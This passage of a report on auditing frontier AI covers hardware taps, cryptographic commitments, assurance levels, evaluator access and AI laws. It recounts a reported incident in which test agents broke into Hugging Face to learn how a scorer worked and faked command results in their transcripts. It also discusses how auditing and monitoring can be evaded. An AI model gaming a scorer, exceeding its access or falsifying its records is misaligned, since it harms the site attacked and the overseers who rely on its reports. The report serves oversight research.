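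The auditor must also be able to trust the tap, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave collusion between the tap and the trainer as an open problem. In their basic model, the tap computes its hashes with a secret key that the trainer's side holds and the auditor does not. Without the key, the auditor can't test guesses about the traffic against the hashes. But the trainer could use the key to compute false hashes, so the auditor must receive the real ones directly from the tap.

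They estimate an overhead of 2–10% of the training cost, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They compare this with an earlier estimate by other researchers that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

| Part of the overhead | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
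| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
| Proofs for one illustrative mix of checks | About 0.33% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Estimate |

The largest overhead figure comes from a model almost 60 times smaller than the target. That overhead also rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it could exceed 10% when training on longer texts. Common ways of splitting a layer across GPUs would add more overhead until someone writes a faster repeatable method.

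### What exists so far

Nobody has built either system as a whole, though researchers have tested some of the parts.

| | Cankaya | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Replies and training on monitored machines | The first training stage of models that use all their parameters for every token |
| Who reruns the sample | Three clusters in an isolated room | The trainer, which then proves the result |
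| What the inspector's side can read | All traffic at the tap, and the sampled records in the room | All traffic at an auditor-owned tap; afterwards only hashes and proofs |
| Cost | Goal of less than 10% of the hardware's price, ideally less than 1% | Estimated 2–10% of the training cost |
| Tested | Exact replay of a small model; early memory-wiping experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company | Repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model; repeatability of messages between GPUs |
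| Still missing | The combined taps and cross-checks, and a test of the whole against attackers | A proof of a complete training step for a language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic |

Network taps are ordinary products. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. The difficulty is making a tap that two hostile states would both accept. For memory tests, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can use timing to tell one server's memory from another's.

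Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be the proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Someone also has to work out which bytes on a cable correspond to which numbers in the training run, because the format that common communication software uses depends on its settings. The basic design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites, all of which matter for current frontier models.

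### Machines that nobody declared

Both designs monitor data centres that the inspector already knows about, and neither includes a method for finding secret ones. A deployer could therefore follow every rule at its declared sites while running forbidden work elsewhere.

Older treaties suggest some approaches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors account for material as well as visiting sites. The equivalent for AI would be a register of chips that their makers and later buyers fill in. Suppose makers have sold 250,000 AI chips to companies in one country, and the country's declared data centres hold 235,000. The missing 15,000 would give the inspector a reason to investigate, like the extra emails in the mail gateway's count. The register would not show where the chips are, and it would miss smuggled ones.

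Inspectors could then look for the electricity use, cooling equipment and construction of a large data centre, or rely on intelligence and whistleblowers. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the missing chips would draw about 21 megawatts. Many ordinary factories and data centres use that much, so power consumption alone would be weak evidence.

The inspector also needs a right to enter a suspicious building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a challenge inspection, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no state has ever done so. A similar right in an AI agreement might be just as hard to use.

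### Compared with the deployer's own log

If all the actions in the invented example had crossed a tap, the inspector would also hold hashes of the 40 missing ones. The taps provide the independent list that a completeness test needs, and the deployer would have to produce the traffic for every sampled action or fail the challenge. The inspector should sample from the hashes and not only from the manifest's list of actions, because the deployer could keep a violation off that list by labeling it a file download.

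The main drawback of this assurance is the access it requires. Inspectors or their equipment would continuously watch the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, the devices they touch and the cables to the taps. The arrangement also creates new secrecy risks for the deployer, which must keep customers' traffic for as long as the inspector may ask for it, perhaps long after it would otherwise have deleted the data.

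Both sides must also agree in advance on what a failed check means. Hardware sometimes flips a bit without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect hundreds of such errors in a large training run. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated each one as cheating, but an inspector who accepted every excuse would let a cheater blame the hardware. Cankaya calls for tests to establish the normal error rate and an agreed series of increasingly thorough investigations.

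Much of the engineering is needed only because each side expects the other to sabotage its chips. A company and its national regulator might accept the same commercial taps and let one independent laboratory rerun the sample. That would be cheaper and quicker to build, but both would have to trust the laboratory with the company's weights and customer data.

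## Outside auditors who depend on the developer's records

An outsider can also investigate a company without taps or proofs by reading its records and questioning its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

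OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart while they took a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Almost all the evidence came from OpenAI, which had a strong interest in the conclusions.

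### What OpenAI handed over

The investigators worked from transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and from a copy of the message board.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
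| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | 1.2 million entries |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | By searching for any mention of the board | 1.2 million entries |

In the early visits, the transcripts the investigators could read depended on what OpenAI thought had happened. The last search was better because it depended much less on OpenAI's judgement. It covered two models between 7 and 13 July and resembled one METR had proposed.

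Wijk and colleagues could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine researchers but could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI says it wiped an earlier message board, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted independent investigations to examine whether such fixes address the root causes and whether particular training runs had caused the behavior.

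### Looking for missing transcripts

On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them. The transcripts that OpenAI had selected therefore covered only a minority of the attack.

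On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time. On 7 August, METR submitted a draft that listed the missing data as a limitation. Five days later, OpenAI invited the team back to analyse a larger set. An investigator without legal powers can still threaten to publish a caveat, which may have helped here.

With the larger set, the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely author. One message had no author in the set. Let f be the share of all messages whose authors are missing. The chance of at most one miss in 100 draws is

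(1 − f)^100 + 100 f (1 − f)^99

This falls to 5% when f is about 4.7%, so the sample gives 95% confidence that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages. Many transcripts also lack short stretches of activity. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This is the completeness test from the invented example, with the message board as the list of actions to look up. But OpenAI supplied the list too, so if it had removed some messages and withheld the matching transcripts, every remaining message would still have had an author in the remaining transcripts.

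OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Forging so much material consistently would have been hard, and these records do not reflect well on OpenAI. Leaving out a separate episode would have been much easier. METR's evidence is therefore stronger for what the agents did than for what they did not do. For example, METR found no agent that alerted a human, but an omitted episode could have included one.

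### False entries that the agents wrote

In this case the measured system, rather than the deployer, falsified some of the records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they found ways to fake the results of their commands. In one transcript, an agent runs a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler fakes, since a successful fake might leave no trace in the transcript.

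Agents may also have been able to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered it, but they had no transcripts to check from the week between the attack's end and the copy.

The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model to read the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. They acknowledge that the model could have misled them deliberately.

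### Comparing the findings with Hugging Face's evidence

Hugging Face had its own logs and its own reasons to find out what happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI realised only on 20 July that this was the same incident it was investigating. The first disclosure therefore did not depend on OpenAI's account.

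Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). It recovered them from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, then compared them with its own platform's logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to this second account, which makes it less independent.

| METR's finding | What Hugging Face's evidence adds |
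|---|---|
| AI agents carried out the attack | Hugging Face reached this conclusion first, from its own investigation |
| The agents lost access on 13 July | Hugging Face says it cut them off that day, and its last reconstructed action is from 13 July |
| The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face has the better evidence, and METR relied on its timeline and OpenAI's for technical details |
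| About 700 agents took part and coordinated on a board | Little, since the board was on OpenAI's systems |
| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Logs can show what the agents took, but the reasons are in OpenAI's transcripts |

Outsiders' ability to judge the agents' motive depends heavily on OpenAI's records. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face first made a stronger claim about the test's answer keys, then replaced it with a statement about apparent connections. METR, which had the agents' reasoning, concluded that the scorer mattered more than the answer keys.

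For a stronger test of completeness, an investigator could draw a few hundred of the 17,600 actions on Hugging Face's list and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI does not control Hugging Face's logs, so it could not hide an agent by deleting it from both sets of records. The test would cover only actions that reached Hugging Face or the outside machine.

### Four levels of assurance

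*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much of an audit depends on trust. Some contributors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | What the auditor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | That much of the information it provides is honest | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
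| AAL-2 | Less, with fewer of its statements taken on trust | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still less | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let a material deception succeed | Enough to rule out such a deception | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access should match the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

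METR's investigation fits AAL-1 best, though it examined a single incident and was not a full audit. OpenAI set the dates, ran the searches and delivered the files. The investigation came closer to AAL-2 in that the investigators read raw reasoning that companies normally keep private, and tested whether the transcripts were complete instead of accepting OpenAI's word. But AAL-2 also calls for a view of risks across the company, which the agreed scope excluded.

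The investigation fell far short of AAL-4, because OpenAI could have withheld an episode without the investigators noticing. Only AAL-4 fully covers the case where a deployer is willing to lie. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots for the upper two levels. Inspectors' instruments and audits run in trusted hardware seem like natural candidates for this work.

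### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar pledge. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still, on 5 October, seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

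Anthropic announced its first detailed terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact some details.

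METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what it had to remove.

This could remove a major weakness of the Hugging Face investigation. If the access includes the archives of agents' transcripts, METR can choose its own search terms, notice a system that nobody mentioned and question the engineer who built it. It could also bring test questions that the developer has not seen.

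Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. The restriction on customer data matters most for monitoring. In the invented example, the agent's 10,000 emails and other actions would presumably count as customer data, so an evaluator under these terms could inspect the monitoring software but not the log. Records of how a deployed model treats its users would presumably be off limits too, so the evaluator couldn't check claims against them.

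Auditors with employee-level access can't recover an action that the logging software never recorded, but they can more easily find out that the software misses some actions.

OpenAI had announced no comparable terms by mid-October. It said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, remaining employees who fear the same treatment will be less useful sources for evaluators.

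### What two laws let an outsider obtain

All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require something similar under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, developers that build the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million must retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the Act's other requirements for assessing and disclosing risks.

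The Act requires the developer to give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It does not expressly let the auditor query the developer's systems or draw its own sample, although an auditor could argue that a proper audit needs both. The audit report must describe its method and the information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell who selected the records.

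The developer may also require the auditor to read materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but make a test like METR's harder. An auditor who cannot take away even a list of sampled messages has to finish tracing them on site, and nobody can easily repeat the work.

The auditing provisions place no general duty on developers to keep records of what a model did. A developer must keep the audit report and any text it redacts from its publications, but it may have deleted its logs from March by the time an auditor arrives in December.

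The European Commission can get evidence more directly. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began in August 2026. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

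The Commission can therefore make its own observations by testing the model, which an Illinois auditor has no express right to do. These tests show how the model currently responds to the Commission's questions. The Commission would still have to ask the provider for a record of what its agents did in July. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect or incomplete answers. The fines give providers a reason to be honest, but the Commission has to discover that something is missing before it can impose one.

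### What a commitment would add

An auditor's visit and a cryptographic commitment make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose OpenAI had sent METR a hash of the message board every hour from 7 July, when the test runs began, until it made the copy on 20 July. That would have been 312 hashes, or about 10 kilobytes. If an agent or an employee had deleted an old message on 19 July, the copy would not have matched the hashes METR already held.

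As with any log, the hashes would not have exposed transcripts that never reached the archive, or entries that were false from the start, such as the faked command results. To find missing transcripts, somebody has to examine the system that creates the records.

An auditor could do this by launching harmless test agents at random times and checking that each one appears in the next commitment. By the earlier spot-check formula, 299 test agents would give a 95% chance of exposing a system that omits 1% of agents from its commitments. The test fails if the developer can recognise the auditor's agents and take special care to log them.

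| Question | What an auditor can do | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does every agent's activity reach the archive? | Inspect the software and launch test agents | Nothing by itself |
| Has anyone changed the archive since? | Little, with only a later copy | Expose the change, if an outsider holds an earlier commitment |
| Did a search return every matching record? | Repeat the search, with permission to read the archive | Prove it without showing the other records |
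| Do the records support the conclusion? | Read a sample and question staff | Prove that an agreed calculation gives the stated result |

The search proof could have helped METR. OpenAI searched its transcripts and handed over the matches, and METR had to trust that the search covered the right archive. If OpenAI had committed to the whole archive, it could in principle have proved that no other transcript matched. Such a proof would probably take a lot of computation for transcripts this long, and letting the investigator run the search is simpler.

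A cryptographic proof is more useful when the logs contain customer data that the auditor may not read. METR, for example, could check how Anthropic's logging software works and hold the cryptographic commitments to the logs. Anthropic could then run an agreed check on the logs and prove the result. METR would vouch for the source of the data, and the proof would show that Anthropic calculated the result correctly.

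### Cost, capture and confidentiality

Outside audits take a lot of work. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days on one incident. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

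Random sampling helps because the sample need not grow with the archive. Brundage and colleagues also recommend automating audits where feasible and continuously monitoring systems that change quickly. These measures don't fully answer Krell, because someone has to decide which list to sample from, and the errors in METR's automated analysis show that audits are still limited by how much people can read.

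The second worry is that auditors come to depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. These ties seem to conflict with Anthropic's own requirement, reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

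METR takes no payment for such investigations, but it accepted the computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure probably applies to every evaluator who needs an invitation.

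A legal duty to accept an audit removes some of that pressure. The Illinois Act also forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and payment that depends on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can grant and revoke auditors' accreditation. Commitments would also help, because if several outsiders hold them, a second auditor can later examine the same records and check whether the first was too lenient.

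Confidentiality is the hardest of the three, because the information companies most want to protect can be what a reader needs to judge the risk. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. METR has responded by withholding its work at Anthropic even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

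METR addressed the redactions by stating at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text said so. Readers therefore have to trust METR, rather than OpenAI, on that point. The Illinois Act requires something similar from developers themselves. A developer must describe, where secrecy allows, what kind of information it redacted and why, and must keep the original for five years.
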